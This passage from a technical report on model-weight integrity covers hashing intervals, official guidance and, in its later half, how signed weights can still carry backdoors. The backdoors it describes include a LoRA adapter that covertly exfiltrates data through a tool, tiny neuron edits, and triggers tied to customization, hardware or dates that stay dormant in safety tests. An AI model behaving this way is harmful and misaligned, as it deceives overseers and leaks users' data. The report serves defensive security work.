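Suppose a thief copies the model team's key at 06:00 and the company revokes it at 14:00, so D is 8 hours. If nodes look up revocations only when they start, every 4.8 hours, the average exposure is 10.4 hours. Hourly lookups reduce it to 8.5 hours, and lookups every minute reduce it to 8 hours and 30 seconds. Changing T cannot shorten the first 8 hours, so once lookups are frequent, the company gains more by noticing thefts sooner, for example by watching the public signing log.

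A hash can detect an altered weight file without any announcement, so D is zero. The file does no harm until the model server loads it. Suppose a node restarts every s hours and runs a full hash every T hours, just before a restart. If the file changes at a random time, the next restart comes s/2 hours later on average and the next hash T/2 hours later. The node therefore serves the altered weights for (T − s)/2 hours on average and T − s hours at worst.

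| Full hash on each node | Altered file unnoticed (average, worst) | Altered weights in service (average, worst) | Hashing across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every start | 2.4 h, 4.8 h | None | 24 node-hours a day |
| Once a day | 12 h, 24 h | 9.6 h, 19.2 h | 4.8 node-hours a day |
| Once a week | 3.5 days, 7 days | 3.4 days, 6.8 days | 0.7 node-hours a day |

The "None" in the first row holds only if the loader uses the same bytes it hashed.

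### What the hashing costs

The figures in the last column come from the 431 s estimate:

200 starts × 431 s = 86,200 s ≈ 24 node-hours

40 nodes × 431 s = 17,240 s ≈ 4.8 node-hours

Hashing at every start takes 2.5% of the fleet's 960 node-hours a day, equivalent to keeping about one of its 40 nodes busy. Hashing once a day takes 0.5%.

Other hardware gives very different totals. *snaproot* (2026), which describes a file-checking service, reports 0.8 GB/s on a processor with special instructions for SHA-256. Its largest test file was 500 MB, so applying that speed to 140 GB is a long extrapolation. The separate hashing pass in Kliukovkin's test was much slower because his disk delivered at most 125 MiB/s. Reading 140 GB at that speed takes about 18 minutes, however fast the processor is.

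| Source of the speed | One full hash | At every start | Once per node per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *snaproot* | 175 s | 9.7 node-hours | 1.9 node-hours |
| *Modelstamp* | 431 s | 24 node-hours | 4.8 node-hours |
| Kliukovkin | 1,186 s | 66 node-hours | 13 node-hours |

The daily totals don't show the worst case for availability. After a power cut, all 40 nodes hash at the same time, so the whole service stays down for another 7 minutes, or 20 minutes on the slow disk.

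A node can avoid the wait by hashing in the background while the model server answers requests from GPU memory. This uses some processor time and disk bandwidth but hardly any serving capacity. It protects less, though, because if node 17 finishes a background hash at 03:00 and restarts at 04:30, it will load any changes an intruder made to the files at 04:00.

### Staggered and random times

If all 40 nodes hash their weights at 03:00 and a faulty script overwrites a file on every node at 04:00, the company finds out 23 hours later. If the nodes spread their daily checks evenly, one of them checks every 36 minutes, and the company finds the change after 18 minutes on average. The first failure has to trigger a check on all the other nodes. Staggering doesn't help when the change affects only one node, because finding it still takes 12 hours on average.

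No fixed schedule would catch an intruder who knows the timetable, alters the weights after one check and puts the original file back before the next. The company could have each node check at a random time each day. This raises the average wait for the next check from 12 to 14 hours, and the longest to almost 48, but prevents the intruder from planning around it. Hashing just before each load is better still, because altered weights would have to be in place at the moment of the check to be loaded.

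### Estimating a worthwhile interval

For accidents, such as disk faults and script errors, the company can weigh the cost of hashing against the harm of a late discovery. Let C be the cost of one full hash in node-hours, r the number of harmful changes per node per hour, and L the harm from one hour of altered weights, also in node-hours. The cost per node for each hour of operation is

C/T + r × L × T/2

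and it is lowest when

T = √(2C / (r × L))

One hash costs 0.12 node-hours. Suppose a node suffers one harmful change in ten years, or 87,600 hours. The best interval then depends on L:

| Harm from one hour of altered weights | Best interval |
|---|---|
| 1 node-hour | 6 days |
| 100 node-hours | 14.5 hours |
| 1,000 node-hours | 4.6 hours, or about every start |

Both r and L are guesses, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. If the true rate is ten times the guess, the best interval is only about a third as long. The formula also assumes that altered weights do harm from the moment the file changes, so the interval is slightly too short for a node that loads them later. It is of little use for predicting attacks, because attackers don't choose their moment at random.

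### Storage that makes the interval unnecessary

With fs-verity or dm-verity, the kernel checks the weights as they load, so the company does not need to hash them separately at each start or on a schedule.

A test of a similar arrangement suggests this adds little time. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, building the model from verified bytes took a median of 6.2 s, compared with 5.6 s for opening the file by its path. The ratio of paired startup times was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.30, so the test can't distinguish a modest slowdown from none. An earlier check had already read the files during boot, so the result doesn't show how long loading takes from a cold disk.

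Protected storage doesn't cover weights that are already in GPU memory. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that digest in the signed statements for every later answer. The weights are therefore hashed again only when the server restarts. In the example service that happens at least every 4.8 hours, but a server that runs for three months would be signing a three-month-old digest. Its operator could hash the weights in GPU memory again every week, or restart the server.

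Kliukovkin mentions a prototype in Sigstore's model-validation operator, a Kubernetes add-on, that runs in a separate container beside the model server and repeats checks on the running service's files. The prototype checks the storage volume, so it wouldn't detect a flipped bit in GPU memory.

Operators can also let fewer people change the weights. Joint guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2024) recommends limiting access to a set of privileged users under two-person control, so that no one can act alone. This lowers r for deliberate changes but not for disk faults.

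### What official guidance requires

The main US rule on the subject is SI-7 in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use. *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the current text. SI-7 requires organizations to use integrity tools to detect unauthorized changes, but leaves blanks for which software and information to check and what to do after finding a change.

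Frequency appears in an enhancement to the control, SI-7(1), which applies to systems in the moderate and high categories. According to myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Integrity Checks*, the organization must choose one or more of these times:

- at startup
- at transitional states or security-relevant events that it names
- at a frequency that it sets

NIST counts restarts as transitional states, and new threats and newly installed software as security-relevant events. It doesn't set a frequency for checks, and FedRAMP assigns no value of its own to SI-7 or SI-7(1). The example company could satisfy the wording by checking only at startup, or by checking once a year. The wording also doesn't define an integrity check as reading every byte, so the company and its assessor would have to agree whether comparing fs-verity digests is enough.

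Other enhancements cover what happens when a check fails. One requires automatic notification. Staggered checks depend on that notification, but FedRAMP includes it only in its strictest class. Another gives automatic shutdown or restart as options. A restart is a poor response to an altered weight file, because the server would load the same file again.

Guidance written for AI systems is no more specific about timing. In October 2025, agencies from eight countries, including the NSA, issued *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security). It recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version (2025) tells organizations to decide which measures to prioritize, and how to apply them, from their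 own risk assessments, which leaves the interval to the operator.

Two other documents touch on the question. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes a guidance sheet that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025 on keeping the data behind AI models trustworthy and resistant to tampering. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA's recent guide to open-source software for federal agencies includes advice on evaluating open-source AI systems.

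No agency appears to have published a specific interval for re-hashing model weights. A company that has to follow one of NIST's overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, should check whether the overlay sets one.

### Where incidents have happened so far

With no official figure for how often to recheck, a company might use past incidents to decide where frequent checks matter most. In *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, an August 2026 Help Net Security interview, Zentera Systems chief executive Jaushin Lee said that most active incidents hit developers' workflows and public package repositories. He said manipulated weights and compromised MCP servers appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. His example of an active incident is a campaign called Phantom Raven, in which attackers register package names that AI coding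 tools have invented and wait for a developer's script or an agent to install the packages.

Lee has a commercial interest in this picture. He argues that dividing a network into isolated segments reduces more risk per dollar than adding tools to monitor AI systems, and Zentera sells that kind of isolation. He also gives no count of incidents. Still, the picture fits the malicious skills on ClawHub and the roughly hundred harmful models on Hugging Face, where the damage came from code or instructions, not altered weights.

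The absence of reported attacks on weights is limited evidence that none have happened, because an operator who never hashes the weights again would not notice one. Lee warns that a single campaign could suddenly turn a demonstrated attack into a real one. His account supports checking plugins and packages at every start, which takes milliseconds, but gives little reason to stop checking weights.

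### Intervals by component and storage

| Component and storage | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, policy and revocation list for every component | At every start, and every minute while running | The checks take well under a second |
| Weights that the node downloads at every start | During each download | Hashing adds almost nothing to the download time |
| Weights in an ordinary writable folder | Full hash at every start | Any account with write access could have changed them |
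| Weights on a fixed, read-only snapshot | On an interval, such as daily at staggered times | The storage provider or a failing disk could still change them |
| Weights that IMA tracks with a change counter | Full hash after each reboot, then on an interval, such as weekly | The counter misses changes made outside the filesystem |
| Weights under fs-verity or dm-verity | Compare the stored digest at every start, with no scheduled hash | The kernel checks the data as the loader reads it |
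| Weights in GPU memory | At each load, and on an interval if the server runs for weeks | File protections don't cover memory |
| Plugin folder | At every start | A 2 MB folder takes about 6 ms |
| Human review of a plugin | On change only, including a change of owner | The review takes a person's time, and the same files need no second reading |
| Malware scan of a plugin or image | On change, and when the scanner's data changes | New data can reveal old malware |
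| Local tool server's image | At every start, through a fresh download or a protected store | A 300 MB image takes about a second to hash |
| Remote tool server's address and certificate | On every connection | Each connection could reach a different party |
| Remote tool server's definitions | Every time the client fetches the list | Hashing 20 definitions takes about 0.1 ms |
| Remote tool server's code | No check is possible | The company never receives the program |

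If the weights are in an ordinary folder and a seven-minute wait at every start is too long, enabling fs-verity is better than hashing once a day. It removes the separate hash from the restart and avoids an average of 9.6 hours of serving altered weights. A daily hash makes sense where the filesystem doesn't support fs-verity and the company can't move the weights.

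## Failures that a passed check does not reveal

A matching hash shows only that the company's weights are the files the model team signed. Something may have gone wrong before the team signed them, in a file the signature doesn't cover, or in the tools that run the check. In most of these cases, a second check would pass too.

### Backdoors that the maker signs

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in its input. Hiding one in an adapter can take little compute and data. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces an attack that uses a LoRA, the most common type of adapter, to make a model secretly send data out through a tool while writing an ordinary reply. The 35 MB adapter took one GPU and 270 training examples to make. In Red Hat's test, the data was invented and the tool only wrote to a local file.

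The adapter was in the safetensors format, but a ban on executable code in model files doesn't prevent this attack, because the model itself calls the tool. If the model team downloaded such an adapter and signed it together with the base weights, every digest would match.

An attacker can also edit weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that changes fewer than 10 dormant neurons, which rarely activate. The changed neurons detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. The method needs no training, and the altered model behaves normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

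Such an edit is tiny. If each neuron has three vectors of 8,192 numbers, which is realistic for a model of 70 billion parameters, ten neurons take up

10 × 3 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 MB

out of 140 GB. Any change alters the digest, however, so the outcome depends on when the intruder makes it. If the intruder edits node 17's copy after the team signed the weights, the next full hash fails. If the intruder edits the team's copy before signing, the signature covers the altered weights and no node will ever see a mismatch. The team can narrow this opening by computing the digests inside the training job, as it writes the files, and signing those.

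A passed integrity check doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when training ended. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

### Why repeating the training settles nothing

Two runs of the same training produce different files, so getting a different digest from a clean second run wouldn't show that somebody poisoned the first. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the differences to rounding and to the order in which GPUs finish their work, whose effects compound over millions of training steps.

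Signed provenance doesn't rule out a backdoor added during training. An intruder who controls the training cluster can produce a backdoored checkpoint with a valid chain of attestations, because the signing systems still work normally. The company then relies on the security of the training environment rather than on anything it can check in the file.

Cesarano and Monperrus's most practical suggestion is to separate the repeatable steps from the rest. Quantization and format conversion usually give the same output from the same input, so a second team could quantize the signed weights on a separate machine and compare digests. A mismatch would mean tampering or a difference in software versions, and either is worth investigating. Only the training step would then depend on an attestation that a known procedure ran under controlled conditions. Trusted hardware could produce that attestation,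 but not yet at the scale of the largest training runs.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Finding a signed backdoor requires examining the weights or the model's behaviour. Microsoft's researchers consider comparison with the original weights the only reliable way to detect edits like Lazarus. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while an implanted neuron appears as a large change to a few vectors. The company could run this comparison once for each new version and store the result with both digests. However, the comparison requires a genuine copy of the base model, so it can't be used on a model trained from scratch.

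Other methods examine an adapter alone. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) computes statistics on an adapter's weight matrices, such as how strongly a few directions dominate them, and flags unusual values without running the model. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a small Llama model, it was 97% accurate, with less than 2% false positives. If these figures cover all 500 adapters, it made about 15 errors, at most 7 of them false alarms, so it passed about 8 or more of the poisoned adapters.

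A flag is less likely to indicate a real backdoor on a public hub, where poisoned adapters are rarer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters have a backdoor. At the same detection and false-positive rates, the method would flag about 92 of them, along with roughly 2,000 clean ones. A person would have to investigate more than 20 flagged adapters for each real backdoor found.

Microsoft has also built a scanner for whole models. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it works:

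1. It prompts the model to repeat text memorized in training, because backdoored models tend to leak their poisoned examples.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from that text.
3. It scores each phrase by its effect on the model, for example whether the output becomes much less random.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and Microsoft doesn't claim that it finds every kind of backdoor. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so the scanner has to work without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It would probably miss a Lazarus edit, since an attacker who doesn't train the model leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorize.

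A check can also run on each request. *LoRAScan* (2026) measures how strongly an adapter responds to a set of clean prompts, using the places in the model where that response varies least. It then sets a limit:

limit = median score + λ × median distance from the median

If five clean prompts score 10, 11, 12, 12 and 15, the median is 12 and the median distance from it is 1. With λ set to 5, the limit is 17, and the service would reject a prompt that scores 30. The limit could stop a trigger that every scan before deployment missed. It could also reject legitimate requests that differ from the clean prompts, so the company would have to choose those prompts from its own traffic.

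CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents another way to check adapters, with two stages of detection before deployment. Microsoft suggests using AI agents to audit weights. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 found most of the Lazarus threat on its own. In the same article, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. His second objection applies to most of these methods, because researchers usually test them on backdoors they made themselves.

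A clean scan is therefore weak evidence, and as with malware scans, the company should repeat it when the scanner improves.

Because a scan can miss a backdoor, the company also has to limit what a backdoored model can do. It can do this without knowing what triggers the backdoor. Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in a sandbox, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions.

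### Tests that pass in one setting and fail in another

A backdoor can stay inactive during every test because the tests don't reproduce the conditions of the live service. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models that works only if the victim adapts the model to a new task through prompt learning, a lightweight form of customization, and the input contains the attacker's trigger.

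In one test, the backdoor trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time before customization, the same rate as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterward. Six published defences did poorly against the backdoor. Two rated all six poisoned models clean, and a third caught the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. Another suppressed the backdoor but ruined the model.

BadBone's experiments used image models, so they don't show that the same attack works on the example company's language model. But they are a good reason not to rely on a scan of the base weights after adding an adapter or a new system prompt. The company should test the combined system and attach the result to the digest of the combined manifest.

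The same weights can also behave differently on different hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates weights whose backdoor stays inactive on an NVIDIA A100 GPU but leads to a shell command on a Mac with Apple's own processor, although the digest is the same on both machines. The attack exploits rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different result.

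Suppose two machines keep three significant digits and add 1,000, 4 and 4:

| Machine | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Adds from left to right | 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, rounded to 1,000 | 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, rounded to 1,000 |
| Adds the small numbers first | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, rounded to 1,010 |

A neuron that outputs only the amount above 1,000 gives 0 on the first machine and 10 on the second. An attacker can train the model to use this neuron as a switch. CertiK first taught a model to request a tool, then trained the switch to suppress the request, which reappeared only on the other hardware.

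CertiK advises auditing a model where it will run. A stored verdict from a behavioural test therefore depends on the GPU type, number format and driver version as well as the six inputs to f. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a driver update can change a model's outputs. If the company upgrades the drivers on its 40 nodes, the signature verdict on the weights still holds, but the behavioural test needs repeating.

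A backdoor's trigger can also be a date. One example from Microsoft's researchers is a backdoor that activates at the start of 2027. Until then, the model would pass every test that uses the real date, including a full re-check on New Year's Eve. Testers can look for this by giving the model false dates, though they would have to guess the right one.

### Files outside the signature

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what happens when somebody signs the weights but leaves out the files around them. Their attack uses two files. One is a wrapper, a script that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer, and the other is a metadata file with settings. When the service runs, the wrapper does the following:

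1. It computes a digest of a marker hidden in its own text, using a secret key, and compares the result with a value in the metadata file.
2. It computes the SHA-256 digest of its whole text, ignoring spacing and comments, and compares that with a second value.
3. If both match, it alters the model's answer. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

A reviewer who opens only the metadata file sees two meaningless digests. The attack also has its own integrity check, because any real edit to the wrapper disables the attack.

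The experiments covered fifteen open and closed models and used harmless alterations, such as a banner or an added disclaimer. The wrapper's two conditions worked correctly every time. The table shows how often the altered answer still came through on the five main models.

| Defence | Altered answers that came through |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Scan of the metadata file | 73–80% |
| Scan of the wrapper | 71–78% |
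| PromptShield, which looks for suspicious text | 68–76% |
| Signed weights, unsigned wrapper and metadata | 75–82% |

The last row shouldn't count as partial protection. A signature on the weights can't affect a script that edits the answer afterwards, and the choice of model hardly matters for the same reason. Arif and colleagues attribute figures below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering. One practical weakness of the attack is that the secret key must be present where the wrapper runs, so an attacker who can only publish files would need someone to put it there.

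Arif and colleagues say that signing the full bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack "by construction". This holds if the attacker changes the files after an honest party signs them. If the attacker signs the bundle, the digests match, and only a policy that limits who may sign can stop the attack.

In the example service, the model team's signature covers every file in the model's folder, but the wrapper is probably in the model server's container image or a separate configuration folder. The company can close this gap with one signed list for the whole service, containing the digests of the model manifest, container images, configuration, plugin folder and approved tool definitions. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a similar list, which they compare to a lockfile. Their list also records which adapter belongs with which base model, so a program can refuse a wrong combination.

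Even a valid signature over every byte of a file doesn't show that all the bytes belong there. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program after the last weights in the GGUF file, which holds both a model's weights and its prompt template. The attacker later changed the template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program.

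The post is self-published, and its title counts downloads as victims. Someone has to run the printed command before a machine is infected, so the number of infected machines is probably lower than the number of downloads.

A company that pinned the first version would have been safe from the second, because the new template changes the file's digest. But the hidden program would already be on its disks, and a reviewer who compared the two versions would see only a short edit to a template. A format check could find the program earlier. The start of a GGUF file describes the weights that follow, so the check can calculate where the file should end and report any extra bytes. If the company removes them, the digest changes and the company has to add its own signature to the cleaned file.

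### Tampered checking tools

Attackers have started to target the checking tools themselves. Techzine reports that a group called TeamPCP put a backdoor into a plugin from the security company Checkmarx that scans code inside Jenkins, a program that runs automated build jobs. The altered release, 2026.5.09, appeared in the official Jenkins marketplace. Checkmarx confirmed the incident and advised users to go back to a version from December 2025. Anyone who had installed the altered release also had to replace every secret the build job could access, including cloud credentials and Kubernetes configurations.

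In March 2026, the same group had compromised two Checkmarx components for GitHub's build service. Techzine lists Trivy, an open-source security scanner, among the campaign's other targets.

If the example company's verification service ran a tampered scanner, the scanner could report malicious files as clean, and every verdict that counted those reports would be unfounded. It could also read the service's signing key, which would let the attacker sign a VSA for any file without scanning it, and all 40 nodes would accept that VSA. Re-verifying with the same scanner would return the same pass each time.

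The company could recover as follows:

1. Revoke the verification service's key, so that nodes refuse every VSA it signed, including any that the attacker made and never put in the company's store.
2. Use download and build logs from other machines to establish when the tampered scanner was in use. The version and time in the VSAs are unreliable, because the attacker could have written anything there.
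3. List the verdicts that entered the store during that period, and any later verdict that reused a scan report from it.
4. Repeat the checks with a clean scanner, on a newly built machine with a new key.
5. If an artifact passed during that period and fails now, find the nodes that ran it, stop it, and replace the secrets it could read.

Suppose the tampered scanner ran from Monday to Wednesday:

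| Verdict entered the store | Artifact | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The Friday before | Weights | Evaluates the original evidence again and signs a new VSA, because the old key is no longer valid |
| Monday | Plugin | Discards the verdict and scan report, and scans again |
| Tuesday | Tool definitions, which need no scan | Has the reviewer confirm the approval, because the attacker could have forged it |
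| Thursday, after the company removed the scanner | Local server's image, with a scan report from Wednesday | Discards both and scans again |

The company can find the Thursday verdict only if its records list the digests of the input attestations, and SLSA makes listing them optional. The nodes computed their own digests of the weights, so they need to read the 140 GB again only if the tampered software also ran on them.

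The company should approve its checking tools by digest, as it does its plugins, and could wait a week before adopting a new release. Waiting gives others time to discover a tampered release but delays security fixes, so urgent fixes need an exception. For important artifacts, the policy can require clean reports from two scanners by different makers, run on separate machines.

### Stolen signing identities

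If a thief uses the model team's key to sign a malicious "version 8", a full re-check passes until the nodes learn that the company has revoked the key. Pinning the nodes to version 7 keeps them on the old weights in the meantime, as long as the thief can't change the pin.

The company can look for forged signatures by comparing each signing event with the team's list of releases. With keyless signing, every event appears in a public log. A thief with an ordinary private key can sign on another computer without leaving a record, so the company might not notice until somebody finds the bad file. Keeping the key in a hardware device that never releases it prevents thieves from signing elsewhere, although an intruder could still send the device files to sign.

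Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an intruder who takes over the signing workflow can sign through it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, this happened in early 2026 to the software project LiteLLM, which Techzine also names as a target. A compromised dependency in its build pipeline let attackers publish a release that stole cloud credentials. The signatures were valid because the legitimate build system had produced the release. Comparing the log with a release list might not have caught it. Requiring a second signature from a separate system would help more, if that system examines the release before signing.

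The company also has to replace every secret an intruder could have copied. When TeamPCP altered the Checkmarx plugin, it renamed the project's repository and taunted the company for failing to replace its secrets "again". That is the attackers' own claim, but one overlooked credential would be enough to let them back in.

### Poisoned caches

A build cache stores downloaded dependencies and partly built files to speed up the next build. The key for each entry is usually computed from a list of dependencies, not from the stored files. If an attacker can write to the cache, a later build may pick up altered files under the expected key. Plugin4Shell and the Cursor flaw also involved trusting a label without checking the content.

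In December 2024, an attacker used this method against Ultralytics, which makes widely used image-recognition software, by planting code in the project's build cache. The project's own release process then published packages containing a cryptocurrency miner. A review of the source code would have missed it, and genuine provenance would still have named the correct repository and workflow. Release builds should therefore start with an empty cache, or at least use one that can't be written to when outside contributions are built. If the software builds reproducibly, the company can also rebuild it on a clean machine and compare digests.

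Attackers can also target the company's cache of verdicts. A full check from the original evidence would expose a false pass, so the company can audit the cache by occasionally running that check and comparing the results. It can audit every stored verdict daily, but auditing a cached digest requires reading the weights.

Suppose each start has a probability p of triggering a full hash. If a false digest affects n starts a day, the chance of finding it within a day is

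1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of starts audited | False digest on one node (5 starts) | Same false digest on all 40 nodes (200 starts) | Hashing across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 87% | 0.24 node-hours a day |
| 10% | 41% | Almost 100% | 2.4 node-hours a day |

A small random audit will probably detect an attack on the whole fleet but miss one on a single node. The intruder must also be unable to alter the audit program, because an altered program could report a false match.

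### What detects each failure

In this table, a full re-check means hashing the files again and applying the current policy with the same tools.

| Failure | Does a full re-check detect it? | Does a cached verdict prolong it? | What does detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights before signing | No | Only after somebody discovers it | Comparison with the original weights, or sometimes a backdoor scan |
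| Edit to the weights after signing | Yes | Yes, if the node also relies on a cached digest | A full hash, or fs-verity as the file loads |
| Backdoor that activates after customization | No | Yes, if the company applies the base model's test to the combination | Tests of the finished combination |
| Backdoor that activates on other hardware | No | Yes, if the tests ran on different hardware | Tests on the hardware and drivers that the service uses |
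| Altered wrapper outside the signature | No | No, because a new check passes too | A signed list that covers the whole service |
| Hidden program at the end of a signed model file | No | Only after somebody discovers it | A check of the file's expected length |
| Tampered scanner | No | Yes, after a clean scanner replaces it | A second scanner from another maker |
| Stolen signing key | Only after revocation | Yes, if the cache key leaves out the revocation list | Comparison of signing events with releases |
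| Poisoned build cache | No | Only after somebody discovers it | A clean rebuild, if the build is reproducible |
| False entry in the verdict cache | Yes | Yes, until it expires or an audit finds it | Evaluation from the original evidence |
| False cached digest | Yes | Yes, because the old pass still matches the recorded digest | A full hash at a random start |
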